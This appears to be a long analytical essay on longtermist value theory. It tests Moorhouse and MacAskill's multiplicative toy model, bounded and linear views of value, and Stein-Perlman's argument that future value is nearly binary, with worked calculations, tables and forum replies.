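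### Multiplying five scores

The same 1 in 32 turns up as an average in Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model. They give the future n scores, each drawn independently from a uniform distribution, so that it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The value of the future is then:

V = x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ

Each score averages ½. When quantities are independent, the average of their product equals the product of their averages, so:

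mean of V = ½ × ½ × … × ½ = 2^(−n)

Each added factor leaves the average score at one half but halves the average value. With five factors, the average value is 1/32, or about 0.03.

To find how often V exceeds some level t, it helps to take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The negative logarithm of a uniform score has an exponential distribution, and five of these added together have a gamma distribution. Writing L for −ln t, this gives:

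P(V > t) = 1 − t × (1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6 + L⁴/24)

The formula gives about 25% for t = 0.034, so a future that beats three quarters of the others scores only 0.034. A future at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48. If that is the highest feasible score, a mostly-great future must score at least half of that, 0.24, and about 1.5% of futures do.

Moorhouse and MacAskill define the best feasible future by the 99.99th percentile, but they use the 99.9th here. At the 99.99th percentile, V is 0.64, so a mostly-great future must reach 0.32, and only about 0.6% of futures qualify. The figures below use the 99.9th percentile to match theirs.

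In this model, nearly everything has to go fairly well, but not perfectly. A future reaches 0.24 if it scores about 0.75 on all five factors, or if it scores 0.4 on one and 0.88 on the other four. It can't reach 0.24 if any score is below 0.24, however good the others are.

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the effect of a single flaw with six example scores: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The scores average 0.78, but their product is 0.021. Without the 0.03, the product would be about 0.71.

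The toy model almost never produces a future like the one in the example. With six uniform scores, only about one future in 45,000 has five scores of at least 0.87 and a sixth below 0.1. Most futures in the model fail because several scores are middling. Five scores of 0.6 are enough to bring the value down to 0.08. In the five-factor version, about a quarter of futures have no score below 0.24, yet only 6% of that quarter are mostly-great. So the model better illustrates how many moderate shortfalls reduce a future's value than how one terrible flaw ruins an otherwise splendid future.

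The five-factor model also doesn't support Dichotomy, which in *Beyond Existential Risk* requires two clusters of futures with little between them. About 38% of the model's futures score below 1% of the best feasible one, 0.2% score above 90% of it, and the other 62% or so are spread out in between.

### When the scores rise and fall together

So far the scores have been independent, so a civilisation that is right about population ethics is no more likely than any other to be right about digital beings. Suppose instead that all five scores are always equal. Each is still uniform and still averages ½, but the value is now x⁵, and its average is:

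∫₀¹ x⁵ dx = 1/6

The average value rises from 0.03 to 0.17 without any improvement in the average score on any question. The 99.9th percentile also rises, from 0.48 to 0.995, because high scores now occur together. About 13% of futures reach at least half of this new 99.9th percentile value. Even if the scores were equal in only a fifth of futures and independent in the rest, the average value would be 0.06, nearly double what it is when the scores are always independent.

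There are good reasons to expect some correlation between the factors. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that future decision-makers might mistreat digital beings because they have the wrong moral beliefs, because they don't care, because they believe convenient falsehoods, or because political opponents block reform. A society with any of these problems would probably do badly on several other questions too, while one that reasons carefully and acts on its conclusions would probably do well on several.

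Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* concludes from the model that it can be better for one person to make all the major decisions, even if that person is expected to do somewhat worse on each one than many separate decision-makers would. On the toy figures, five perfectly correlated scores could each be 28% lower and the average value would still be as high as with independent scores. But perfect correlation also makes disasters more likely, raising the chance of a future worth less than a thousandth of the maximum from 18% to 25%.

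The argument also assumes that whoever gets one question right tends to get the others right. A dictator could be right about wellbeing but badly wrong about digital rights, and giving one person both decisions would then produce no correlation between them. Forethought lists reasons against seeking power for yourself, including that you might use it less nobly than you expect, and treats the concentration of power as one of the main risks to a good future.

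Factors can also trade off against each other, as they do if goods are substitutes in production. Suppose two scores are shares of the same resources, so that y = 1 − x, and the civilisation picks x at random. The average product is 1/6, lower than the 1/4 for two independent scores. But the best possible product also falls, from 1 to 1/4, because no civilisation can score 1 on both. A random split therefore gets two thirds of the best possible value on average, and 71% of splits get at least half. With five goods, a random division gets about a fifth of the best possible value on average, compared with about 3% when the scores are independent.

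Competition for resources therefore makes mostly-great futures more common here, because it lowers the standard they have to meet. This does not help a civilisation that optimises for an incomplete list of goods, because it will give the missing good no resources.

### How much depends on the set-up

Any count of factors is partly arbitrary. The treatment of digital beings could be one factor or two (their welfare and their political rights). If both are independent and uniform, the split halves the average value of the future, although nothing about the future has changed. To keep the average the same, each new score would have to average about 0.71 instead of 0.5. So you can't choose the list of factors first and then assume that every item on it is uniform.

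Moorhouse and MacAskill offer the model only as a toy, and nothing in their argument supports the uniform distribution in particular. If a civilisation usually handles each question fairly well, with scores spread evenly from 0.8 to 1, then the average value is 0.59 and nearly every future is mostly-great. If each score instead has a 90% chance of being 1 and is otherwise 0, then 59% of futures are perfect and 41% are worthless, which closely resembles Dichotomy. All three versions multiply five scores, so we can't infer how rare good futures are from multiplication alone.

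The exponents matter just as much. The exponents in the weighted product discussed earlier for essential goods add up to 1, so with five equally weighted factors, that product is the fifth root of Moorhouse and MacAskill's. Taking the root doesn't change how futures rank, but it raises the share that are mostly great from 1.5% to 41%.

| Version of the model | Average value | Value at the 99.9th percentile | Futures reaching half of that |
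|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent uniform scores | 0.031 | 0.48 | 1.5% |
| Six independent uniform scores | 0.016 | 0.33 | 1.0% |
| Ten independent uniform scores | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.4% |
| Five equal scores | 0.17 | 0.995 | 13% |
| Five independent scores between 0.8 and 1 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 98% |
| Fifth root of the product of five uniform scores | 0.40 | 0.86 | 41% |

The right exponents depend on what the factors are. If they are amounts of different goods and value is linear in resources, the product needs the root, because doubling every good should double the value, not multiply it by 32. If they are different aspects of one total, the plain product can be correct. Moorhouse and MacAskill correctly say that total utilitarianism is multiplicative in this way. It adds up wellbeing, but the total equals the number of lives times their average wellbeing, so a civilisation that creates half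 as many lives as it could, at a tenth of the best average, gets 5% of the possible value. This product is just another way of writing the sum, and it doesn't imply that any good is essential.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also support the model with two comparisons. Individual wealth is roughly lognormally distributed, as you would expect if it were the product of many independent factors. The people who do well on every factor, including luck, end up hundreds of times richer than those who do well on most. Similarly, someone with good health, close friends and a comfortable income but severe depression may have a level of wellbeing much closer to the median than to that of the best lives.

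These comparisons are about causes. Talent and luck help to produce wealth, and money and health help to produce wellbeing, but the model is meant to describe how things that are valuable in themselves combine. Income and health could multiply in producing happiness while happiness and knowledge simply add up. The depressed person's case doesn't settle the matter, because a hedonist who adds up pleasure and pain can explain it by saying that depression takes away the pleasure that the money and friends would otherwise have brought.

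### Futures worse than nothing

Every score in the model lies between 0 and 1, so the model can't represent a future worse than extinction. But several of the errors on the list, such as tolerating vast amounts of suffering, could lead to such a future.

Allowing negative scores doesn't fix this. A future that scores −0.5 for wellbeing and −0.5 for justice would get +0.25 from multiplying the two, as if the injustice made up for the misery. If only wellbeing can be negative, increasing any other factor makes the product more negative. That is reasonable for population size, since doubling a miserable population makes things twice as bad, but giving miserable people more knowledge or friendship shouldn't make things worse.

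A better repair is to keep the product for goods and subtract a separate term for bads. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, estimates that suffering should count about four to ten times as heavily as happiness. Suppose a civilisation spends 1% of its resources on producing suffering as efficiently as the best use of resources produces happiness. With a weight of ten, this subtracts 0.1, three times the average value of the five-factor product, so the average future would be worse than extinction.

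MacAskill expects people to create bads less often than they miss chances to create goods, so he wouldn't accept 1% as a typical figure. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse says that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, and that they don't think such futures are very unlikely or safe to ignore. That is a fair reason to limit an essay, but the average value of the future could depend more on these negative futures than on any factor in the product.

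### Shulman's objection and MacAskill's answer

If the future is likely to score very low, we seem to have a lot to gain by improving it. MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that the future, if we survive, will be worth 10% of the best feasible one. Removing all risk to survival would then add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as the best would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

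In a comment on 10 August 2025 on the summary by MacAskill and colleagues, Carl Shulman objected to the use of fragility in this argument. If value is a product of many factors and almost all of them will go wrong, fixing one leaves the rest wrong. That fix might multiply the future's value by ten but only raise it from 10^(−10) of the optimum to 10^(−9).

Shulman thinks the worlds that matter most are the robust ones, where better reasoning, better bargaining and greater wealth systematically lead people to get things right. In those worlds the greatest danger is a disruption, such as a permanent dictatorship under someone with strange whims, and preventing it could secure nearly all the value of the best possible future.

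MacAskill replied the next day that Shulman is right if there are a hundred factors, but perhaps not if there are five. The toy model supports this. Raising one of five uniform scores to 1 lifts the average value from 1/32 to 1/16. This gain of about 0.03 is as good as a three-percentage-point increase in the probability of a perfect future. With a hundred factors, the same change gains less than 10^(−30).

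MacAskill suggested that work on improving the future may have the most impact when value is multiplicative but the factors are few. He added that you could aim at worlds where society has already got all but one factor right. If the remaining factor's score is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the others are all 1, raising it to 1 adds 0.5 to the total value on average. You could also try to improve all the factors together. Raising the average of five independent scores from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies the average value by about 2.5.

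His first reply is hard to reconcile with the essay's own list of thirteen possible errors, which isn't presented as complete. Thirteen independent uniform factors would give an average value of about 0.0001. MacAskill can answer that many of the errors overlap or share a cause, so there may be far fewer than thirteen independent factors. That seems plausible to the extent that the same careless or selfish people would cause most of the errors. But having fewer independent factors would also make the future less fragile than the long list suggests.

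A very large number of factors also causes a problem for the scale. Another commenter, OscarD, asked whether anything important happens in the best 0.01% of futures, which lie above the point that defines the "best feasible" future. With five uniform factors, they contribute only about 0.2% of the total expected value, so ignoring them does little harm. With a hundred, they contribute about 99.9%, which would make "best feasible" a misleading name.

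Moorhouse pointed out on 12 August that correlation between factors can raise the expected value without raising the average of any factor. He suggested that this could describe Shulman's own priority, which is to prevent the disruption of a future that would otherwise go right.

MacAskill agreed with Shulman that worlds deserve extra attention if they would go well because people will come to see what is valuable and pursue it. He did not accept the argument for worlds that would go well merely because the correct moral theory is easy to satisfy. That case involves a comparison between theories, and reaching 100% on an undemanding theory needn't be worth as much as reaching 100% on a demanding one. He said that treating the two as equal seems natural only because of the notation.

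## How narrow the target is on different theories of value

Moorhouse and MacAskill give another argument that few futures come close to the best one, based on how value could grow as a civilisation uses more resources. This argument doesn't depend on multiplying factors, and it would work even if there were only one good, so that omitting friendship lost no value.

Common-sense intuitions count against theories on which the target is narrow. MacAskill and colleagues compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 10% chance of a truly best-case future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. Their own intuitions strongly favour the utopia. If extinction is worth 0 and the best-case future is worth 1, anyone who agrees values the utopia at more than 0.1. Anyone who would refuse the gamble at any odds values the utopia at 1, which implies that billions of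 galaxies could hold nothing better than life around one star.

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view easygoing if, on that view, many futures come close to the best feasible one, and fussy if few do. To make this precise, they imagine that humanity survives and that nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcomes as such. A view is fussy if very few of the resulting futures, say under 1%, are mostly-great. Fussiness doesn't imply pessimism, because people might try harder than the definition assumes. In the next essay of the series, they point out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because people designed them.

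### When value is linear in resources

On a linear view, each region of space contributes to the total value independently of the others. A perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would have one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. A civilisation must also use the galaxies it settles well. If it settles 70% of the available galaxies and gets 70% of the possible value from each, it achieves 49% of the best feasible value, just short of a mostly-great future.

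Scale alone may not be much of an obstacle, since a civilisation might spread to most of the reachable galaxies out of curiosity or greed, without anyone aiming at the good. Producing as much value as possible from those resources is harder to do by accident. Because each region adds to the total value independently of the others, a single arrangement of matter gives the most value per unit of resources, barring exact ties, and the best outcome repeats that arrangement everywhere.

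The target can be narrow even on a theory with only one good. A hedonist has no other goods to leave out, but she could still lose almost all possible value by filling the galaxies with the wrong kind of happy mind.

A commenter on the forum post *Good v. Optimal Futures* suggests a way to separate the possible sources of failure:

value of the future = resources × values × efficiency

Here "values" means beliefs about how best to use resources, and "efficiency" means skill at acting on those beliefs. The post's author replied that strong forces might push humanity to use its resources fully and skilfully, but was less confident that its values would become the best ones. The post's main example is simulated minds. A future full of them is vastly better than any other if they count morally, and worthless if they don't. Getting this wrong would be a mistake about who can have goods, and it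 could ruin the future even if the list of goods were complete.

### Are the best uses far better than the rest?

Linear views are fussy only if most of the likely uses of resources fall well short of the best use. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this condition holds, because value per unit of resources is probably fat-tailed. In a fat-tailed distribution, extreme cases are much more common than in a bell curve, and a few of them can account for most of the total. Wealth, city sizes and scientific citations follow this pattern, and the cost-effectiveness of health programmes appears to as well. These are only analogies, since none of them is a measure of something valuable for its own sake.

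Reports of intense experiences provide closer evidence. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky said that one might trade ten years of life for the few seconds of bliss his epilepsy brought him. If the bliss lasted ten seconds, that trade would value each second about 30 million times as much as a second of ordinary life. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that either man would have made the trade, but add that the two had very similar brains, and that very different minds might have much better experiences.

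In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) propose that the intensity of human pleasure and pain varies at least a hundredfold. They surveyed 97 adults about the two most intense experiences they could remember, and over half rated the top one at least twice as intense as the other.

Suppose the intensities of people's experiences follow a Pareto distribution, a standard fat-tailed curve, with a tail index of 1. Half of all people would have a top experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, however many experiences they had. If intensities instead followed a thin-tailed exponential curve and each person had a thousand experiences, only about 0.2% of people would.

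The answers are hard to take literally, though. Ecstasy has no unit of measurement, and "twice as intense" may just mean "clearly more intense". Gómez-Emilsson and Percy call the survey a pilot. It tested two of their five predictions, and they claim only tentative support. Even a perfect survey of human experience would provide little evidence about minds that nobody has built.

*Beyond Existential Risk* examines a much stronger claim, the "extremity of the best", which is roughly that the near-best uses of resources are on average more than a thousand times as valuable, per unit, as the other likely uses with positive value. MacAskill and Assadi recommend agnosticism about this claim.

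They deny that what most possible uses are like shows what likely uses will be like. Almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car, yet General Motors makes cars, so the fact that almost every arrangement is worthless doesn't show that a worthless one is likely. A footnote to Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay comes close to this inference when it defends the claim that the target is narrow by saying that most possible uses have essentially no value.

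MacAskill and Assadi add that the distribution must have a ceiling, because a given amount of matter and energy can support only so much computation. Calling the distribution fat-tailed doesn't specify where that ceiling is. On the same Pareto curve as before, if the ceiling is a thousand times the minimum, only 0.1% of uses are at least half as good as the best, but if it is four times the minimum, a third of them are.

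Psychology offers some evidence for thin tails. According to Weber–Fechner laws, perceived brightness or loudness grows with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasant feelings may behave similarly. But MacAskill and Assadi note that this pattern could hold within each kind of experience even if some kinds are far better than others. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, yet holding a baby may be vastly better than eating ice cream.

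MacAskill and Assadi also ask you to compare ten years as good as the best experiences of your life with three days of the best possible experience, followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Three days is a little under a thousandth of ten years, so if you prefer the ten years, you don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best you have had. But you may prefer them only because you can't imagine the best possible experience, since we didn't evolve to reach the highest possible wellbeing. The question is even harder on other theories of wellbeing. They see no way to tell whether the deepest possible appreciation of the most beautiful possible object would be a thousand times better than ordinary enjoyment of a sunset.

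These doubts are compatible with linear views being fussy. Fussiness requires only that most of the likely uses have less than half the value of the best one, so a three- or fourfold gap would be enough. MacAskill could therefore call fat tails likely in August 2025 and be agnostic about the thousandfold gap in January 2026 without contradicting himself.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's claim that uncertainty alone is enough to make the target narrow is less convincing. Suppose a thin-tailed curve gives a use worth more than 20 units a chance of 1 in 500 million, and a fat-tailed one gives it 1 in 20. If you think the curves equally likely, your overall chance is about 1 in 40, so your expected distribution is fat-tailed. But Moorhouse and MacAskill define the best feasible future by the probabilities of someone much better informed than we are. That person would presumably know which curve was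 right, so our uncertainty would imply only a 50% chance that the target is narrow.

Moorhouse and MacAskill raise another objection to their own view. A classical utilitarian might use resources to look for ways to create infinite value, or to bargain with distant civilisations or with whoever may be simulating us. She would try the most promising options first, so each extra galaxy would be worth less to her than the last. They answer that this target still looks narrow, because very few futures would pursue anything so unusual.

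### A limit on the value of the whole universe

On linear views, even a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. A natural response is that value has an upper bound. If it does, for any fixed loss of value there is some probability so small that no prize, however large, justifies accepting that loss for that chance of winning it.

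Here is a simple bounded formula:

f(x) = x / (1 + x)

Suppose value has an upper bound of 1, and we measure the amount of good in common-sense utopias. One utopia is worth 0.5, which is already half the bound. Ten are worth 0.91, and no number of them reaches 1.

But the bound could apply to the value of the whole universe, which is probably enormous and may well contain a vast number of other civilisations. Suppose those civilisations already account for a million units of good. Adding one unit then raises f by about a trillionth, and adding ten units raises it by 9.9999 times as much, compared with only 1.8 times as much when the background is empty. This is because a small enough piece of any smooth curve is almost straight. People who accept this kind of bound should therefore rank humanity's options much as a linear view does, which makes their view fussy again.

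It also seems odd that aliens we will never meet, or the ancient Egyptians, could affect how much it matters to help someone today. *Beyond Existential Risk* treats this as a general problem for bounded views.

### A limit on the difference humanity makes

An upper bound on value could instead apply to the difference humanity makes, regardless of what happens elsewhere. Returns would then diminish within the range of outcomes we can affect, so a common-sense utopia could achieve most of the value possible.

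Views of this kind can favour the option that is worse for the universe. Suppose the rest of the universe contains either 0 or 10 units of value, with equal chances. A safe plan adds 2 units either way, for a total of 2 or 12. A risky plan adds 13 if the rest contains 0 and removes 7 if it contains 10, for a total of 13 or 3. The risky plan's even chances of 3 and 13 are better than the safe plan's even chances of 2 and 12. But if our own contribution has a low upper bound, gaining 13 counts for little more than gaining 2, while losing 7 counts heavily. The safe plan then ranks higher, which violates stochastic dominance.

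Even without that problem, a great deal depends on how a view combines goods (g) with bads (b), such as lives of suffering. MacAskill and colleagues distinguish two formulas:

separate aggregation: value = f(g) + h(b)

joint aggregation: value = f(g − b)

With separate aggregation, you apply one curve to total goods and another to total bads, then add the results. With joint aggregation, you subtract total bads from total goods and apply a single curve to the difference. For illustration, let bads follow the same curve as goods with the sign reversed, so that h(b) = −b/(1 + b).

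| Future | Separate | Joint |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units of good, 1 of bad | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| 5 units of good, none of bad | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 10²² units of good, 1 of bad | just under 0.5 | almost 1 |

The last row describes a civilisation that has settled all 10²² reachable stars and uses them all perfectly except for one, which is full of misery. With separate aggregation, that star removes half the achievable value, and the future narrowly fails to be mostly-great. For comparison, the same fraction of the world's wealth, which Moorhouse and MacAskill put at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent. The target is narrow here entirely because a mostly-great future must contain almost no bads, not because goods, scale or efficiency are lacking.

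How narrow the target is also depends on how low the bound is. Suppose x perfectly used stars get a civilisation a fraction f(x) = x/(x + K) of the way to the bound, so that K stars get it halfway. Bads follow the mirror-image curve.

| K | Value of a utopia around one star | Stars in perfect use for a mostly-great future, with no bads | Bad stars that prevent one, with all others perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
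| 1 | 0.5 | 1 in 10²² | 1 in 10²² |
| 10²⁰ | about 10⁻²⁰ | 1% | 1% |
| 10²² | 2 × 10⁻²² | 33% | 23% |
| No bound | 10⁻²² | 50% | 25% |

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider raising the bound and reply that the view then becomes approximately linear, and therefore fussy. Judging by the table, though, the bound can rise a long way before that happens. With K at 10²⁰, a civilisation that used every star at 2% of the best efficiency, with no bads, would get about two thirds of the possible value, which looks fairly easygoing. Their better reply is that such a view has little to recommend it, because people were drawn to bounds to make the common-sense utopia score well, and here it scores almost nothing.

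Badness may have no limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense infernotopia", in which the whole solar system supports beings in excruciating pain. Suppose a technology would either end civilisation painlessly before this began or make the hell ten times larger. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only if the chance of the painless ending is above 90%. A lower bound would make the gamble look much better, because past a certain point extra suffering would barely count. Under the symmetric curve with K = 1, a hundred-thousandth of one utopia would more than make up for adding a trillion stars of misery to a world that already had a million.

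Removing the lower bound creates a different problem. If a utopia around one star is close to the best possible future, but badness grows with every star, the worst future is about 10²² times as bad as the best one is good. Even a one in 10²² chance of that worst future would then make humanity's survival bad in expectation. Someone could avoid this conclusion by believing that aliens would settle our part of the universe if humanity died out, and that they are more likely than we are to fill it with misery.

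### Joint aggregation and later proposals

Joint aggregation with a low bound is the easygoing option, since a future with many bads can still be mostly-great if it has even more goods. Its characteristic problem is scale-tipping. If a million galaxies of bads exactly cancel some larger number of galaxies of goods, the total value is zero, the same as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around one star would then make the future mostly-great. On a linear view, the same star would add only one part in 10²² of the best feasible value.

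OscarD, a commenter on the summary by MacAskill and colleagues, proposed a way round this:

value = average welfare × c(number of individuals)

The function c rises ever more slowly as the population grows, except in worlds of negative value, where it stays linear. One extra utopia among countless galaxies hardly changes the average or the number, so it doesn't tip the scales. MacAskill replied that, apart from the linear part for bad worlds, this is the simplest "variable-value" view, which Yew-Kwang Ng had already proposed. He agreed that it avoids scale-tipping but thought that it otherwise differed little from joint aggregation. He argued that the view still has to be applied to the difference we make, or it becomes linear in practice. He also objected that it still makes the value of a life depend on unrelated lives elsewhere, and that it probably still implies near-term extinction is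 good in expectation. OscarD accepted these as important weaknesses and said he favoured the total view anyway.

The formula limits how much value extra people can add, but it puts no limit on average welfare. Suppose the best feasible future has at least as many people as the common-sense utopia, and their lives are on average a thousand times as good. The utopia then can't score above 0.001, however little the extra people add. The target may therefore be narrow on this view because a future needs very high average welfare to score well, even if it doesn't need a huge population.

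In *The Saturation View*, MacAskill and Christian Tarsney have since developed a different kind of bound. On this view, the value of a life or experience depends partly on how many similar ones already exist, and near-duplicates add less and less. Distant aliens therefore reduce the value of our lives only if their lives are similar to ours. As *The Reified Referent* explains, a world of varied, excellent lives is better than one with the same total welfare in identical copies of the best life.

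On this view, variety is part of the target, and repeating the best arrangement in every galaxy would miss it. Variety needn't mean several goods, since a hedonist could accept the view and try to create as many kinds of pleasure as possible. MacAskill doesn't claim that anyone should believe the view outright, and he finds some of its implications for very bad worlds hard to accept. For example, torture doesn't seem any less terrible because someone far away has already suffered in the same way. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked why value should have a hard ceiling when a logarithm also gives diminishing returns. A logarithm has no upper limit, so a large enough number of barely happy lives could again outweigh a utopia.

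### Comparing the theories

Most of us aren't certain of any of these views, so we need a way to weigh them against each other. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who gives a third of their credence to each of three:

| Outcome | Unbounded (linear) | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
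| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The 0.0001 is a placeholder for a tiny value. Averaging across the row gives the common-sense utopia a value of 0.53, but this assumes that the distance from extinction to the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. The views don't support that assumption, because each one fixes only the ratios within its own column.

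Now compare two options. The safe one has a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best feasible future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious one has a 70% chance of the best feasible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If dystopia means the worst feasible future, the three-view table gives these averages:

| What the views agree on | Safe option | Ambitious option |
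|---|---|---|
| The distance from extinction to the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| The distance from the worst future to the best | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| The distance from the worst future to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Pairwise matches between views | 167 | 1,667 |

Each row has its own unit, so values can be compared only within a row. The safe option wins overwhelmingly in the top row and loses in the other three, although the probabilities and the three views are the same in every row.

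The last row uses a method that Moorhouse and MacAskill find fairly plausible. Suffering seems to be equally bad on the linear view and the view bounded only above, so those two can share a scale for bads. The distance from zero to the upper bound seems to be the same on the two bounded views, so they can share a scale for goods. Linking the three views this way makes the best feasible future worth 10,000 on the linear view and 1 on the others, so almost everything then depends on the linear view.

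Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the methods in the other rows because they depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Someone using those methods would then have had to cut the linear view's weight in decisions about familiar things to less than a billionth of what it had been, which is absurd. In their calculations, the safe option comes out narrowly ahead under a statistical method that gives every view the same variance across possible outcomes. Under that method too, the best feasible future is worth more on the linear view than on the bounded ones. They conclude that the fairest ways of handling this uncertainty are themselves fussy.

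*Beyond Existential Risk* gives a reason to be wary of such methods. MacAskill and Assadi consider scales on which all views give the same value to something small, such as avoiding a stubbed toe. On such a scale, a view that makes the best uses of resources a thousand times as good as most others gets far more influence than one that makes them ten times as good. Views with factors of a hundred thousand or ten billion would get even more. If your credence falls fiftyfold at each step from a thousand to a hundred thousand to ten billion, credence times factor still doubles at the first step and rises two-thousandfold at the second. The expected value of the best use of resources may then have no finite limit, and the decision is controlled by whichever view has the largest factor.

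The linear view might also deserve much less influence than the pairwise method gives it. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention the possibility of dividing influence between the views before knowing what the world is like. The linear view would then get most of its influence in worlds where people could create far more value than they can in ours, perhaps an infinite amount, leaving very little for ours. If it had none here, the last row of the table would be 0.77 for the safe option and −499 for the ambitious one.

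## The argument that the future will be near-optimal or near-worthless

If value is linear in resources, a civilisation that used half the galaxies perfectly and left the rest empty would get half the value of the best feasible future. Linearity therefore allows many middling futures. But in *Value Is Binary*, Stein-Perlman assigns substantial probability to near-optimal futures (at least 99% of the optimal value) and to near-zero ones (between −1% and 1%), and very little to anything else.

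His argument comes down to five premises:

1. Once a civilisation reaches technological maturity, value is roughly linear in resources.
2. Civilisations that aim at the good converge. They end up with nearly the same technology, ethics and resources, so they produce nearly the same value.
3. Efficient ways of promoting the good aren't efficient ways of promoting anything else, so a civilisation that aims at something else produces almost no value.
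4. Nobody optimises for the bad.
5. A single set of values ends up in control.

Anyone who accepts all five should expect the future to be either near-optimal or near-worthless, but could still think one outcome far more likely than the other. Stein-Perlman separately judges that humanity has a substantial chance of building superintelligence, reaching technological maturity, solving ethics and then optimising. He has little idea what the result would look like, and it might contain a great many very small minds or a few very big ones.

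If he is right, maximising expected value means maximising the probability of a near-optimal future, which he finds easier to think about. He presents this as a rough heuristic and an empirical approximation. He says that even if value seems very nearly binary, we shouldn't dismiss a project out of hand just because it works by changing futures outside the two groups or improving futures within one of them.

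### What happens without each premise

A small success, such as a common-sense utopia around one star, achieves almost none of the possible value if value is linear in resources, but it could achieve half or more if value has a low upper bound. Stein-Perlman accepts that his conclusion fails for anyone who denies that astronomical-scale goods are astronomically better than Earth-scale ones. It also fails for anyone who thinks some plausible Earth-scale bad would outweigh the astronomical-scale goods.

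Without convergence, the upper group would be empty. The 99% threshold is very demanding. The formula mentioned earlier, proposed by the commenter athowes, multiplies resources, values and efficiency, so a civilisation that does equally well on all three needs about 99.7% on each to reach 99% overall. With 97% on each it gets 91%, which is near-best by Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition but falls in neither of Stein-Perlman's groups. A civilisation that tried hard to do good but reached the wrong ethical conclusions would do much worse, because orthogonality would put it close to zero.

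Stein-Perlman partly protects this premise by applying it only to civilisations that have solved ethics. It isn't surprising that civilisations resemble each other once they have the right answer and both the technology and the will to act on it. But this restriction makes it harder to believe that humanity has a substantial chance of being one of them.

Without orthogonality, some futures in the lower group would have values well above zero. If the by-product rate of the good were 30%, a civilisation that used all its resources efficiently for some other purpose would still achieve 30% of the optimum. The rate would have to be below 1% for that civilisation to stay in the near-zero group.

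If somebody might optimise for the bad, there is a third group of futures with values far below zero, and maximising the probability of a great future can be the wrong aim. Suppose the optimum has a value of 1, and a cautious plan gives a 50% chance of reaching it and otherwise leads to a future of zero value. A bold plan gives a 52% chance of the optimum, a 5% chance of a future as bad as the optimum is good, and otherwise a future of zero value. The bold plan makes a great future more likely, but its expected value is 0.47, compared with 0.50 for the cautious plan.

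The premise about control rules out compromise. Stein-Perlman recognises that a civilisation might strike a grand bargain to maximise something like min(x, y), the smaller of the amounts of two goods. He thinks this would require several agents with different values to keep real bargaining power after technology matures, which he considers unlikely. He expects powerful agents either to converge on the same preferences or all to have preferences that produce almost no value. If some had good values and others didn't, the future's value could be almost anywhere between zero and the optimum, depending on their shares.

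### The argument from scale

A simpler argument for a nearly binary future is based on how widely value could vary. In *How binary is longterm value?*, Grilo (2022) asked forum readers how they thought future value was distributed, and William Kiely answered that the distribution was roughly binary.

Kiely counted one happy life today as one unit of value and put the maximum at about 10⁵⁰ units per century. He based this on a forecast of the highest annual output that Earth's economy and its descendants would reach in the next billion years, which topped out at about 10⁴² trillion dollars. That is roughly 10⁴⁰ times today's output, which supports about 10¹⁰ people, so the maximum is 10⁵⁰ if value keeps pace with output, an assumption he called highly dubious. His forecast put a lot of probability near the top output, a lot below 10¹⁵ trillion dollars, and much less in between. He didn't argue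 for that shape, but challenged doubters to produce a plausible forecast over so many orders of magnitude that wasn't approximately binary.

Grilo replied that a distribution can cover that range without being binary. It could, for instance, be loguniform, meaning that every order of magnitude is equally likely. Suppose value spreads evenly in this way over 50 orders of magnitude. For any share t of the maximum down to 10⁻⁵⁰:

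P(value > t) = log₁₀(1/t) / 50

For t = 0.01 this gives 2/50, or 4%. For t = 0.99 it gives about 0.01%. So 96% of futures are near-zero, and those between 1% and 99% are over 450 times as likely as those above 99%. Scale alone therefore predicts a near-zero future. Expecting a second cluster at the top requires a further reason, such as convergence.

Grilo also suggested a lognormal distribution with a median near 10¹⁵ and a 95th percentile around 10⁴², optionally cut off at an upper limit. If the limit is 10⁴², only about 1.5% of the probability lies above 10⁴⁰, a hundredth of the limit.

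A commenter on Stein-Perlman's note initially thought that futures worth between 1% and 99% of the optimum might be ten times as likely as those above 99%. The commenter later decided that they were probably less than a tenth as likely, because 1% is only two orders of magnitude below the optimum, out of dozens. But the range above 99% covers less than a two-hundredth of one order of magnitude, so spreading probability evenly across orders of magnitude supports the commenter's original view.

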